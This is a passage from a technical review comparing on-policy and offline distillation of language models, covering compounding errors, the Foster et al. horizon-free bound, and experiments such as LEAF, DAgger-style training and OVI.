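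On-policy expert corrections, in which the teacher finishes an attempt that the student began, also beat plain imitation. Lauffer and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder students with 7 and 32 billion parameters on whole teacher attempts, whole student attempts or corrected attempts, keeping only attempts that passed the tests, and again evaluated the students on SWE-bench Verified. Corrected attempts gave better results than whole teacher attempts at both sizes. A mixture of the two worked best, and with it the 32B student scored several percentage points higher than with imitation alone. The researchers conclude that agents need both kinds of data.

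Training on whole student attempts often hurt performance. It lowered the 32B student's score even though every attempt had fixed its bug, because many contained repeated actions and pointless file reads, which the training reinforced. Training in the student's own states did not help when the labels were the student's own actions.

### How far the students drift from their teachers

Both groups also measured drift directly. Lauffer and coauthors used a text-embedding model to convert the history of each attempt up to a given turn into a vector, then compared the distributions of student and teacher vectors. The distance between them grew steadily during the attempt, at about the same rate for the 7B and 32B students, even after the students had trained on the teacher's attempts. Separate sets of teacher attempts stayed close to each other throughout. However, a student that fixes a bug in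 a different but valid way also moves away from its teacher on this measure, so a growing distance doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

Li and colleagues measured how much the student disagrees with its teacher in the states the student itself reaches, which is closer to what the theory of DAgger is about. They had the 4B student attempt 100 tasks at several stages of training and measured the disagreement as reverse KL, averaged over the tokens. With SFT, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then gradually rose to about 0.126. With DAgger-style training, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

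They interpret the rise under SFT as covariate shift, the imitation-learning term for a mismatch between the states a student trains on and the ones it encounters. That is plausible, but an overtrained student could also disagree more with its teacher everywhere, including on the teacher's own attempts, and they measured disagreement only on the student's attempts. Even after the rise, SFT on fixed traces left less than half of the original disagreement in states the student generated.

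### Do the students recover better?

A student can raise its benchmark score by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them, and the score does not distinguish the two. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 sort the failed attempts by cause. Only 1.5% of the on-policy distillation student's attempts and 2.1% of the DAgger-style student's ended without a submitted fix. Of those, 44.3% and 22.7% respectively were stuck in a loop, but that is about three attempts against about two, too few for the percentages to be informative.

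Loops were far more common in the compressed models of Chen and colleagues, who followed offline distillation with training on rollouts. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model whose loops they had examined, the share of MATH-500 attempts that ended in repetition fell from 70% to 17% after the training on rollouts, and the share that ran out of tokens fell from 95% to 53%. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, compared with 27.2% for the uncompressed model. The model may have learned to leave loops, or it may have stopped entering them.

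*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures repair more directly. In its method, LEAF, a model first makes 20 attempts at each training problem, mostly with its previous attempt and the feedback on it in the prompt. The model is then trained by on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher's prompt is one that had led to a correct answer. For comparison, the researchers had the original model rewrite the correct answers as clean solutions, without the failed attempts and corrections, and used these for SFT.

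They then had each version make ten attempts at the training problems, again with feedback. The table shows how often a wrong answer was followed by a right one.

| Model and subject | Original | After LEAF | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, programming | 26.3% | 14.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 15.9% | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 16.7% | 21.5% | 29.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, programming | 29.7% | 30.3% | 25.3% |
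| Olmo-3-7B, mathematics | 24.9% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 28.7% | 50.8% | 28.4% |

LEAF raised the rate at which models corrected their wrong answers in five of the six cases, though in two of them by about a percentage point or less. The largest increase was for Olmo-3-7B in science, where the share of right answers that the model replaced with wrong ones on the next attempt also fell from 21.6% to 6.9%. SFT corrected more of Qwen3-8B's wrong science answers than LEAF did, but the model also replaced 11.4% of its right answers with wrong ones after SFT, compared with 3.0% after LEAF.

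After training with LEAF, Qwen3-8B was much worse at correcting its wrong answers in programming, though it may not have lost the ability. Its accuracy when starting afresh, without feedback, had risen from 45.6% to 57.5%, so the problems it still got wrong were probably harder. Averaged over all ten attempts, the original and trained models were almost level, at 65.8% and 65.6%. LEAF seems to have taught the model to solve immediately the problems it previously needed feedback to solve.

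These rates come from a single training run per model and from problems used in training. They also measure revision of a finished answer, usually after the model has been given feedback on whether the answer was wrong. None of these experiments test whether a model can detect its own mistake halfway through a solution, when it gets no such feedback.

On new problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 64.7% over three benchmarks after LEAF, compared with 59.4% before training and 58.2% after SFT. On MATH-500, SFT lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 76.9%, while LEAF raised it to 91.9%. But LEAF also more than doubled the length of its MATH-500 answers, while SFT shortened them, so some of the accuracy gap may come from longer reasoning.

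### When the loss changes along with the states

The most one-sided comparison at an equal number of training steps comes from the compressed models. Chen and colleagues continued training from the same checkpoints on either the teacher's solutions or the student's rollouts, with the same prompts, learning rates and number of samples per step. Training on rollouts did better in all 16 comparisons. One 1.7-billion-parameter model started at 20.6% on MATH-500 and reached 23.2% with more fixed solutions, compared with 45.6% with rollouts. Doubling or tripling the mathematics training on fixed solutions barely improved results.

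Compared with the offline training, the training on rollouts used different states, used reverse KL instead of forward KL, and added a reward for correct answers. Because the experiment changed all three at once, it can't show how much each contributed to the gain.

The direction of the KL alone can change what a student is trained to do. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a student with several teachers. Under forward KL, the ideal student gives each complete response the average of the teachers' probabilities. Under reverse KL, it gives each response their geometric mean, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

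Suppose one teacher gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.99, and another has no idea and gives it 0.5. With equal weights, the ideal student under forward KL gives the right answer a probability of

$$\frac{0.99 + 0.5}{2} \approx 0.75,$$

and under reverse KL

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.5}}{\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.5} + \sqrt{0.01 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.91.$$

Reverse KL keeps more of the expert's knowledge here. If the second teacher instead gives the right answer a probability of only 0.0001, reverse KL does worse, and its student gives the right answer a probability of about 0.09, compared with about 0.50 for the other student. Drifting into unfamiliar states can't explain either result, because each response counts as a single choice and the student has unlimited data. Di and colleagues add that a single teacher can produce the same effect if training also keeps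 the student close to its starting model, which then acts as a second teacher.

### Changing only the states

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* comes closest to isolating the effect of the states the student trains on. The experiments distil 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students in medicine, science and Countdown, which consists of arithmetic puzzles like making 24 from a given set of numbers. They separately vary the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. Every comparison uses the teacher's full distribution, 150 training steps and three random seeds.

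The best average accuracy was 72% when training on the student's text and 73% when training on the teacher's. The choice of loss mattered far more. Accuracy with forward KL stayed between 71% and 73% across text sources and learning rates, while accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

The researchers then generated Countdown training text from blends of the teacher and the student, ranging from text likely only under the teacher to text likely only under the student. Training with forward KL gave over 80% accuracy across the whole range. At the lower learning rate, reverse KL worked well on text that was likely under the student and badly on text that was likely under the teacher.

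The difference comes from the gradients. Forward KL's gradient with respect to a token's logit never exceeds 1 in size, so changing a few of the states cannot change the average update by much. Reverse KL's gradient has no such limit, and it is largest on tokens to which the student gives high probability and the teacher almost none, which turn up in the student's own text. A developer who uses reverse KL therefore has a good reason to train on rollouts, but one who uses forward KL may get the same accuracy from a fixed dataset at lower cost.

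Training on rollouts did help on harder problems. When students trained on three-number puzzles were tested on four-number puzzles, those that had learned from their own rollouts scored 10 to 15 points higher under both losses. This advantage did not reliably last through further training. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the strongest students were ones that had started from offline distillation, and some of them had solved almost none of these puzzles before the reinforcement learning.

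*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) combines the skills of several expert models in one student. With careful tuning, offline training on the experts' own text recovered their abilities about as well as on-policy distillation did. A badly chosen learning rate can make either method look weak, so tuning also matters when interpreting the other comparisons.

The controlled experiments did not test very long solutions, where compounding errors should do the most damage. The teachers' solutions in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, while reasoning models write many thousands. In one further test, on mathematics problems with solutions of about 622 tokens, training on rollouts with reverse KL gave the best MATH-500 accuracy at the lower learning rate. The researchers ran each condition once and call the advantage suggestive.

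## Do errors still compound when the student can represent its teacher?

Foster and colleagues proved that ordinary SFT can avoid compounding errors if some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly. Their bound on the student's lost reward depends on the number of traces it learns from and has no factor for their length. Experiments on language models by Zhang and colleagues agree with the theorem, but each teacher in those experiments started out as a copy of its student.

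### The next-token loss measures whole traces

Where the classical analysis counts single disagreements with the teacher, Foster and colleagues start from the complete trace. A student's probability of writing a trace $y^\star$ is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up:

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}) = \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x).$$

Minimising the SFT loss therefore selects the weights that make the complete training traces most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, and statisticians have long known how fast it converges when the model can represent the true distribution.

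The standard result measures convergence in *Hellinger distance*. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over complete traces, its square is

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_y \Big(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2,$$

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no trace in common. Suppose the teacher always writes the same solution to a problem, and the student writes that solution 90% of the time. Then $D_H^2 = 2 - 2\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.103$, close to the 10% chance that the student departs from the solution anywhere.

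Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the student's weights can produce, $|\Pi|$ the number of them and $n$ the number of training traces. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared distance between the fitted student and the teacher is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. If the teacher is deterministic and the total reward of an attempt lies between 0 and $R$, then

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 4R\,D_H^2 \;\le\; \frac{8R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

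The horizon $H$ does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 traces, a right-or-wrong reward and 99% confidence, the student's success rate would be at most 1.5 percentage points below its teacher's, whether the solutions have ten tokens or ten thousand.

For a real language model, the bound is far too loose to give a useful figure for the loss. Eight billion 16-bit weights can produce up to $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ policies, and the bound would guarantee nothing until the student had seen about 700 billion traces. The theorem is still informative about how the loss grows with length.

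### Why the length drops out

The classical calculation multiplies two worst cases. After $n$ traces, the student's rate of disagreement with its teacher per step, $\varepsilon$, can still be of order $\log|\Pi|/n$, and a student with that rate can lose as much as $RH\varepsilon$. Neither bound can be improved on its own, but the same student need not reach both.

Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher on 1% of steps, and each trace has 100 steps. If the disagreements are scattered at random, about 63% of attempts contain at least one, so they can cause many attempts to fail. But most training traces also contain a step that this student would get wrong, so a few traces are enough to expose the flaw. If the student is instead wrong at every step on 1% of problems and perfect on the rest, exposing the flaw might take a hundred traces, but the student fails on only 1% of problems. The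 classical calculation treats mistakes as both slow to detect, like the concentrated ones, and widely damaging, like the scattered ones.

In the proof, Foster and colleagues avoid this by considering whether student and teacher differ *anywhere* in an attempt. An attempt on which they never differ is the same text whoever writes it, so the probability of a difference is the same in the student's states as in the teacher's. They then assume that every attempt with a difference loses its whole reward, so they don't need to know what the student does after a mistake, which fixed traces don't show.

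The theorem also weakens the argument from $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. That formula holds for a fixed $\varepsilon$, but for the same number of traces, longer ones give the student more steps to learn from, so $\varepsilon$ can fall as $H$ rises. Foster and colleagues suggest that when language models do amplify their errors, the cause may be difficulty in fitting the teacher, from sources such as the architecture, data or optimiser, rather than a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

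### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the student can represent the teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that without this assumption, the error of log-loss training can grow with the horizon even with unlimited data. The teacher must also be the policy that the student is meant to match. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), if the traces come from a noisy version of a better teacher, offline learning can need exponentially many traces to match the better teacher.

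The student must also use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. A student with separate parameters for each step has to learn $H$ policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$. In the table, $C$ is $\log|\Pi|$ when the steps share parameters, and its value for a single step when they don't.

| Total reward | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
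| At most 1, for example for a right answer | order $C/n$ | order $HC/n$ |
| Up to 1 at every step | order $HC/n$ | order $H^2C/n$ |

The quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues belongs in the bottom right corner, so it does not contradict the theorem. A mathematics problem with an answer checker and a transformer student belongs in the top left.

Even with shared parameters, $C$ may not stay fixed, because longer tasks may need a more complex policy. Real-valued weights also make $\Pi$ infinite. Foster and colleagues extend the theorem to infinite $\Pi$. Their bound depends at most logarithmically on the horizon for simple parametric models, but it can grow faster with the horizon for richer ones.

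The guarantee also requires the optimiser to find nearly the best fit. If its total log loss per trace exceeds the minimum by $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the bound on lost reward rises by an amount of order $R\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. Because $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is a sum over all the tokens in a trace, a constant excess per token makes the bound grow with the length of the trace, although Foster and colleagues describe the increase as independent of the horizon. An average excess of 0.001 per token, for example, adds up to 1 over a 1,000-token trace, which is enough to make the guarantee uninformative for a right-or-wrong reward.

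Language models usually sample their tokens, and a teacher that does so is harder to match than a deterministic one. The bound is then of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|}{n}} + \frac{R\log n\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the teacher's random choices affect its reward. There is still no $H$, but halving the square-root term takes four times as many traces. The variance $\sigma^2$ never exceeds the variance of the total reward, so for a teacher that answers 95% of problems correctly it is at most 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05.

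Foster and colleagues show that counting disagreements gives the same rate as log loss when the teacher and the candidate policies are deterministic and the student fits every training step perfectly. Log loss has an advantage when the fit is imperfect or the teacher is random. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that log loss can fail when a deterministic teacher's actions are continuous, such as the movements of a robot's joints. That case does not apply to a language model, which chooses from a finite vocabulary.

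### When interaction can still help

Foster and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any number of traces $n$ and any horizon $H$, they construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. When there is a reward at each step, every method loses at least an amount of order $H/n$ on this problem. The bound holds even if the student can query the teacher in states the student itself reaches, and even if the teacher can repair any mistake while losing only one unit of reward. So for some sets of policies that include the teacher, interaction cannot improve on SFT.

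This is a worst-case result, so gains on particular problems are still possible. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) points out that it also measures cost in whole annotated traces. A developer who pays for each label might do better by asking the teacher to label a few well-chosen states.

With log loss, DAgger's guarantee is of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/n$ when the steps share parameters. If the only reward is a 1 at the end, this beats the SFT bound only when $\mu$ is below about $1/H$. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, the teacher would have to recover from any wrong token with its success rate falling by less than 0.1 percentage points. If each step has its own parameters, the factor $H$ disappears from this comparison, and DAgger's bound is better whenever $\mu$ is well below $R$.

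Interaction can also spare the student from learning something difficult. In one two-step example, the teacher's first action follows a complicated random pattern, while the right second action is easy to learn and makes up for any first action. An offline student has to learn the pattern, because its traces don't show how to recover from a different first action, and it needs more traces the more complicated the pattern is. DAgger lets the student make a poor first choice and learn the correction, which takes few attempts however complicated the pattern is. Because the example has only two steps, this advantage doesn't come from preventing errors from building up over a long attempt.

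In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a general method. Their student only needs to represent the teacher's value function, which gives the expected reward after each action and can be much simpler than the teacher's policy. They prove that the method works if the student can query the teacher in the states the student reaches, and that no offline method can do the same without further assumptions. On simulated control tasks, their method did better than behaviour cloning and DAgger, especially when the student's network was much smaller than the teacher's.

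A student can also gain by looking for informative states. In an example from Foster and colleagues, one state reveals which of two possible teachers is the real one. The teacher never goes there, so fixed traces don't include it, and DAgger doesn't look for it either. A student that deliberately visits the state identifies the teacher in a few attempts. Foster and colleagues call this example and the two-step one somewhat contrived, and neither shows how often such gains occur in practice.

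### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

To test the theorem, Foster and colleagues trained students on tasks whose length they could vary. Each student started from random weights but had the same architecture as its teacher, so it could represent the teacher exactly. The researchers scaled the rewards so the teacher's total reward was about the same at every length.

Longer attempts did not hurt the student on two tasks. In Walker2d, a simulated figure learns to walk, and horizons ranged from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider, with horizons up to 300, students did slightly better on longer attempts. The researchers explain that longer traces contain more examples. These tasks suit the theorem well because walking for 500 steps takes the same skill as walking for 50.

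The results were less clear on the language task. The researchers trained a small transformer to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing every open bracket in the right order, and then trained a second one to imitate it. With the same number of traces, the student fell further behind its teacher as the number of symbols it had to write rose from 10 to 40. The decline was milder on a driving task with obstacles over the same range.

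Foster and colleagues attribute the decline to harder tasks, since a longer bracket string can require the model to keep track of more open brackets. As evidence, they show that a measure of the size of the teacher's weights grew with the horizon for brackets and much less for driving. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, which allows the loss to grow if the policy becomes more complex. But the size of the weights is only a rough measure of complexity, and compounding errors would also have made the student worse on longer strings, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Also, 40 symbols is very short compared with a written solution.

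### Language models that imitate a trained copy of themselves

Zhang and colleagues tested the theorem on models that reason in text. They improved a base model by reinforcement learning to create the teacher, then trained the original base model to imitate it, either by SFT on the teacher's samples or by on-policy distillation. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so some setting of its weights must reproduce the teacher.

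| Task | Base model | Longest response allowed in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1,024 tokens |
| GSM8K (word problems) | Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on reasoning traces | 4,096 tokens |
| DeepScaleR (competition mathematics) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8,192 tokens |

On all three tasks, SFT on the teacher's samples matched the teacher's accuracy. On-policy distillation was no more accurate and learned no faster. The speed result goes beyond the theorem, which covers how much data a student needs but not how easily an optimiser finds the solution.

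Zhang and colleagues also ran SFT on data from other sources. For Countdown they used the dataset's ground-truth solutions, and for GSM8K they used traces from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the problems. Both students were much less accurate than the students that had learned from the reinforcement-trained copy, even though DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the stronger teacher on GSM8K.

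The same pattern appeared outside the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained the Countdown students on puzzles with numbers and targets up to 100, then tested them on four-number puzzles with numbers up to 125 and targets up to 300. Both students of the reinforcement-trained teacher did about as well as the teacher, while SFT on ground-truth solutions did much worse. During the GSM8K training, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5 points with either method when the teacher was the trained copy, but by more than 2 points after SFT on DeepSeek's traces. The poor generalisation and forgetting that other researchers have associated with SFT may therefore come largely from its training data.

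### What these experiments can and cannot rule out

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a student's inability to represent its teacher is a key reason why on-policy training helps. The experiments with trained copies partly support this, since on-policy distillation brought no gain when the student could represent the teacher. But they didn't test on-policy distillation from the ground-truth solutions or from DeepSeek's model, so they don't show that it would have closed the gap in those cases.

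They also do not establish that the students were unable to represent the other data. Text from another source differs from the student's own in style, length and method, and a student might be able to reproduce it but need many more examples to learn how. A finished Countdown equation may also omit the trial and error that a model uses to find one. Separating these explanations would require a teacher that the student can represent but that behaves very differently from it.

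The reinforcement-trained teachers probably differed little from the student, since each started from the student's own weights. For Countdown and GSM8K, the researchers trained the teachers for only about 300 steps, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. They did not report how far the teachers moved. If a teacher and student already predict mostly the same tokens, there are few errors to compound, and even under the classical theory the methods should differ only slightly.

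A similar experiment gives a rough idea of the distance. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and MATH, with reinforcement-trained models of various sizes as teachers. A 7-billion-parameter student taught by a trained copy of itself reached its best accuracy at a reverse KL of about 0.10 per token from its starting point. That is well below the 0.27 that Li and colleagues measured for an untrained software agent, although the tasks were different. Over a 300-token solution, 0.10 per token still adds up to about 30, so the trained student's typical solutions were extremely improbable before training.

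Another weakness is that the traces may have been short. The table gives only upper limits on their length, and Zhang and colleagues do not report averages. Countdown and GSM8K can be solved in far fewer tokens than the limits allow. DeepScaleR is the most demanding of the three tests, but its limit of 8,192 tokens is well below the 23,000 that a recent version of DeepSeek-R1 used per AIME problem.

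Thinking Machines came closer to testing long solutions with a more distant teacher that the student could represent. But a model other than the on-policy teacher wrote the traces for their SFT stage, so the experiment doesn't show whether SFT on that teacher's own traces would have done equally well.

Bao and colleagues confirm the main result on more models. When the teacher was a trained copy of the student, SFT on the teacher's samples came within one point of on-policy distillation at all five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. SFT scored slightly lower each time, with one run per condition.

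The gap was much larger when a small model taught a large one. A 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with on-policy distillation from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, and 28.4 points less with SFT on that teacher's samples. The student presumably had ample capacity to copy such a small model, so neither compounding errors nor a lack of capacity is a likely cause. The teacher itself scored only 39.8%, and one pass of SFT on its samples brought every student down to about that level. SFT therefore met the theorem's guarantee that a student will do nearly as well as its teacher. On-policy distillation did better because the student picked up some of what the teacher had learned while keeping its own greater ability.

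## What if the student cannot match the teacher, or the teacher makes mistakes?

The guarantee Foster and colleagues proved for SFT doesn't cover a student that is too small to copy its teacher, or a teacher whose mistakes the student should not copy. Four theoretical papers study these cases and give different reasons why training on rollouts might help.

### When SFT selects the wrong student

If no student can copy the teacher exactly, training has to select an imperfect one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* compares the student that SFT selects with the best one available, using the squared Hellinger distance to the teacher. If this is $\varepsilon^2$ for the best student, then on some problems it is of order $H\varepsilon^2$ for the student SFT selects, even with unlimited data, where $H$ is the number of tokens. For a right-or-wrong reward,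 the lost reward is at most the unsquared distance, so the bound on it grows with $\sqrt{H}$, which is a factor of 100 over 10,000 tokens.

A made-up example shows how length can cause this. A teacher always writes the same 100-token solution to a given problem, and a developer can train only two possible students.

- Student A copies the teacher perfectly on 99% of problems. On the other 1%, the teacher uses an unfamiliar notation. A gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.1 and fails.
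- Student B gives the teacher's first step a probability of 0.2 on every problem. It copies the rest perfectly, but a wrong first step always leads to a wrong answer.

A solves 99% of problems and B solves 20%. Their average SFT losses are

$$\text{A: } 0.01 \times 100 \times \ln 10 \approx 2.30, \qquad \text{B: } \ln 5 \approx 1.61,$$

so SFT selects B. If the solutions were shorter than 70 tokens, A would have the lower loss. Each token of the unfamiliar notation adds to A's loss, but however long those solutions are, they cost A only 1% of its reward.

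Having the teacher label the students' own attempts doesn't necessarily change the result. Suppose the teacher's next tokens are easy to predict after a wrong first step. B then agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the first step, so its loss on its own states is still 1.61. A's loss is still 2.30 if it has the same trouble with the notation in the states it reaches.

SFT can do even worse when a student gives one of the teacher's tokens a probability near zero, because the loss on that token has no upper limit. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can prevent this by mixing a small share $\lambda$ of them into the student's before taking the logarithm:

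$$\log\big((1-\lambda)\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) + \lambda\,\pi_T(y_t \mid s_t)\big).$$

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs* proves that this change limits error amplification to a factor of about $H$, ignoring logarithmic terms and the dependence on the allowed failure probability.

### Can a better method remove the dependence on length?

Fixed traces contain enough information to avoid the factor of $H$. The $\rho$-estimator compares candidate students in pairs on complete traces, and each trace can contribute only between −1 and 1 to a comparison. In the example, the unfamiliar notation lowers A's score by at most 0.01, while A's advantage on the other problems raises it by about 0.38, so the method selects A. The method is impractical for a model with billions of weights, however, because those weights can produce too many students to compare.

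Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the factor for any efficient algorithm that learns only from samples must grow at least as fast as some positive power of $H$, even for a simple class of models. This result does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$, and it does not cover students with access to the teacher's probabilities.

The barrier in the paper's title applies to methods that fit the student one step at a time. On some problems, such a method does worse than the best student by a factor of order $H$ in squared distance, even with exact knowledge of the teacher and even if it accounts for its own earlier choices when fitting the next step. Interaction alone does not remove the barrier, because it also applies to Forward, an interactive algorithm that trains a separate policy for each step on the states that its earlier policies reach.

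The proof's setting differs from that of a language model in two major ways. The student has separate parameters for every step, whereas a transformer uses the same ones throughout. The proof also uses problems on which the best student's squared distance from the teacher is only $2^{-H}$. For 20 steps that is about one in a million, so the error is still negligible after multiplying by 20. It is still unknown whether other interactive algorithms can avoid this factor.

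Distance from the teacher can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it. On AIME problems, the difference in response lengths alone showed that the two models' output distributions were at least 30 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100, but their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. Much of the distance between a student and its teacher may come from style.

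### When the teacher rarely shows what the student could learn

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues include the reward in their analysis. They treat a whole response as one action, so errors cannot compound across steps. Offline learning can still fail if the teacher almost never writes the correct solutions that a limited student could learn.

The proof uses problems with three possible responses. The teacher nearly always writes a solution that is right but beyond the student's ability. The student can produce only the other two, which are simpler methods, one right and one wrong. Suppose the teacher uses the right simple method once in 1,000 attempts and never uses the wrong one, and there are 100 equally common kinds of problem. For about 90% of the kinds, 10,000 traces will include no example of the right simple method. The student has to guess between its two methods on those, so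 it fails on about 45% of all problems. After 100,000 traces, it still fails on about 18%.

In general, let $C$ be the largest ratio between the probability that the best student gives a response and the probability that the teacher gives it. Here $C$ is 1,000. After $n$ traces, every offline method loses at least an amount of order

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{C\log|\Pi|}{n}\right\}$$

on some problem, even though both the teacher and the best student answer perfectly. If the student can represent a perfect teacher, the best student can be an exact copy, $C$ is 1 and this obstacle disappears.

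An online student can try one of the simple methods and ask for the teacher's probability of that response. That probability is 0.001 for the right method and 0 for the wrong one, so one query per kind of problem is enough to identify the right method.

This advantage depends on getting probabilities from the teacher. A teacher that could only write text would give its own solution 999 times in 1,000, whatever the student had tried, so DAgger-style training on whole responses would do no better than SFT here. A developer who could read the teacher's probabilities for all three responses would not need the student's attempts. But real problems have too many possible solutions to list, and the student's rollouts determine which of them the teacher scores.

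### When the teacher's scores lead to a good student

A teacher can be accurate and still give scores that mislead a limited student. Zhang and colleagues derive a condition that rules this out. They split the teacher's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ into three parts:

$$f\big(\pi_T(y \mid x)\big) = \alpha\, r(x,y) + h(x,y) + b(x).$$

In on-policy distillation, $f$ is the logarithm. The reward $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is how much being right raises the score. The function $h$ covers everything else the teacher favours, such as brevity. The term $b$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it does not affect comparisons between those responses.

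Now consider all the students whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best student's score. The condition is that none of them gains more than $\delta$ over the best student through $h$. Any student whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible then loses at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \delta}{\alpha}$$

in reward compared with the best student. If a right answer adds 5 to the score, while $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.5, the loss is at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points of accuracy.

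The condition holds if the teacher's other preferences are weak compared with its preference for right answers. It can also hold if the student cannot act on those preferences. For example, a teacher may favour short solutions, but if every student that can solve the problems needs long solutions to do so, a worse student does not score higher by writing short ones.

Zhang and colleagues use an example to show how the condition can fail. Each response is a point on a plane, and it is right if its vertical coordinate is at least 0. The teacher's responses scatter around (−2, 2), and 97.7% of them are right. The student's responses scatter equally widely, but training can move their centre only along a fixed line.

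| Where the student's centre can lie | Centre after minimising reverse KL | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| On the vertical line through 0 | (0, 2) | 97.7% |
| On the diagonal where both coordinates are equal | (0, 0) | 50% |

The student on the diagonal could be right almost every time if its centre moved to (5, 5), but that would take it further from the teacher. Its accuracy stays at 50% however long it trains, because staying on the diagonal forces it to compromise between matching the teacher's vertical position, which affects the reward, and matching its horizontal position, which does not.

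A developer can't check the condition from the teacher's scores alone, because it also involves the reward. Zhang and colleagues estimated the bound after training a 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. Training with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the student's average AIME accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8%, while training with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound was tighter for Skywork, as the theory predicts, but two teachers are too few for a strong test.

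Their guarantee for limited data also covers a simpler procedure than on-policy distillation. The starting model writes responses once, the teacher scores them, and the algorithm reweights them to compare possible students. The guarantee replaces $C$ with similar ratios that use the starting model's probabilities instead of the teacher's. In the example with three responses, a starting model that chose the right simple method half the time would lower the largest ratio from 1,000 to 2. This supports training on text that the student wrote, but it doesn't show that training requires new rollouts as the student changes.

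### Learning which steps are good instead of which step the teacher takes

A student that can't reproduce its teacher's choices may still be able to learn which choices are good. In the puzzle of making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1, the openings 8 × 3, 2 − 1 and 8 + 3 all keep 24 reachable. If a perfect teacher chooses among them by some complicated but irrelevant rule, a student that copies the teacher's policy has to learn that rule. Learning the teacher's values instead only requires learning that these openings are worth 1 and that 8 − 3 is worth 0.

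The interactive method of Viano and colleagues, called OVI, trains a student of this kind. The student never sees the reward, so it can't measure the values directly. OVI starts from the exact formula for the student's lost reward, which adds up the difference in value between the teacher's action and the student's at each step. The true value function is unknown, so the algorithm uses the worst case over a class $\mathcal{Q}$ that contains it:

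$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\, \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim d_\theta}\big[\,Q_t(s_t, a_t^T) - Q_t(s_t, a_t)\,\big],$$

where $a_t^T$ is the teacher's action and $a_t$ is the student's.

OVI repeatedly finds the function in $\mathcal{Q}$ that gives the teacher's actions the largest advantage over the student's, and moves the student towards actions with high values under that function. Once no function in the class shows a large advantage, the true value function can't show one either, so the student earns almost as much reward as the teacher. The algorithm finishes the policy for one step before it collects states for the next.

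Training one step at a time resembles Forward, which is subject to the next-token barrier, but that barrier concerns how closely a student matches the teacher's distribution. OVI's student can write quite different solutions as long as they earn nearly the same reward as the teacher's.

Without further assumptions, an offline method using this approach needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the teacher's policy. Viano and colleagues also show that some value-based offline methods can fail even with unlimited data.

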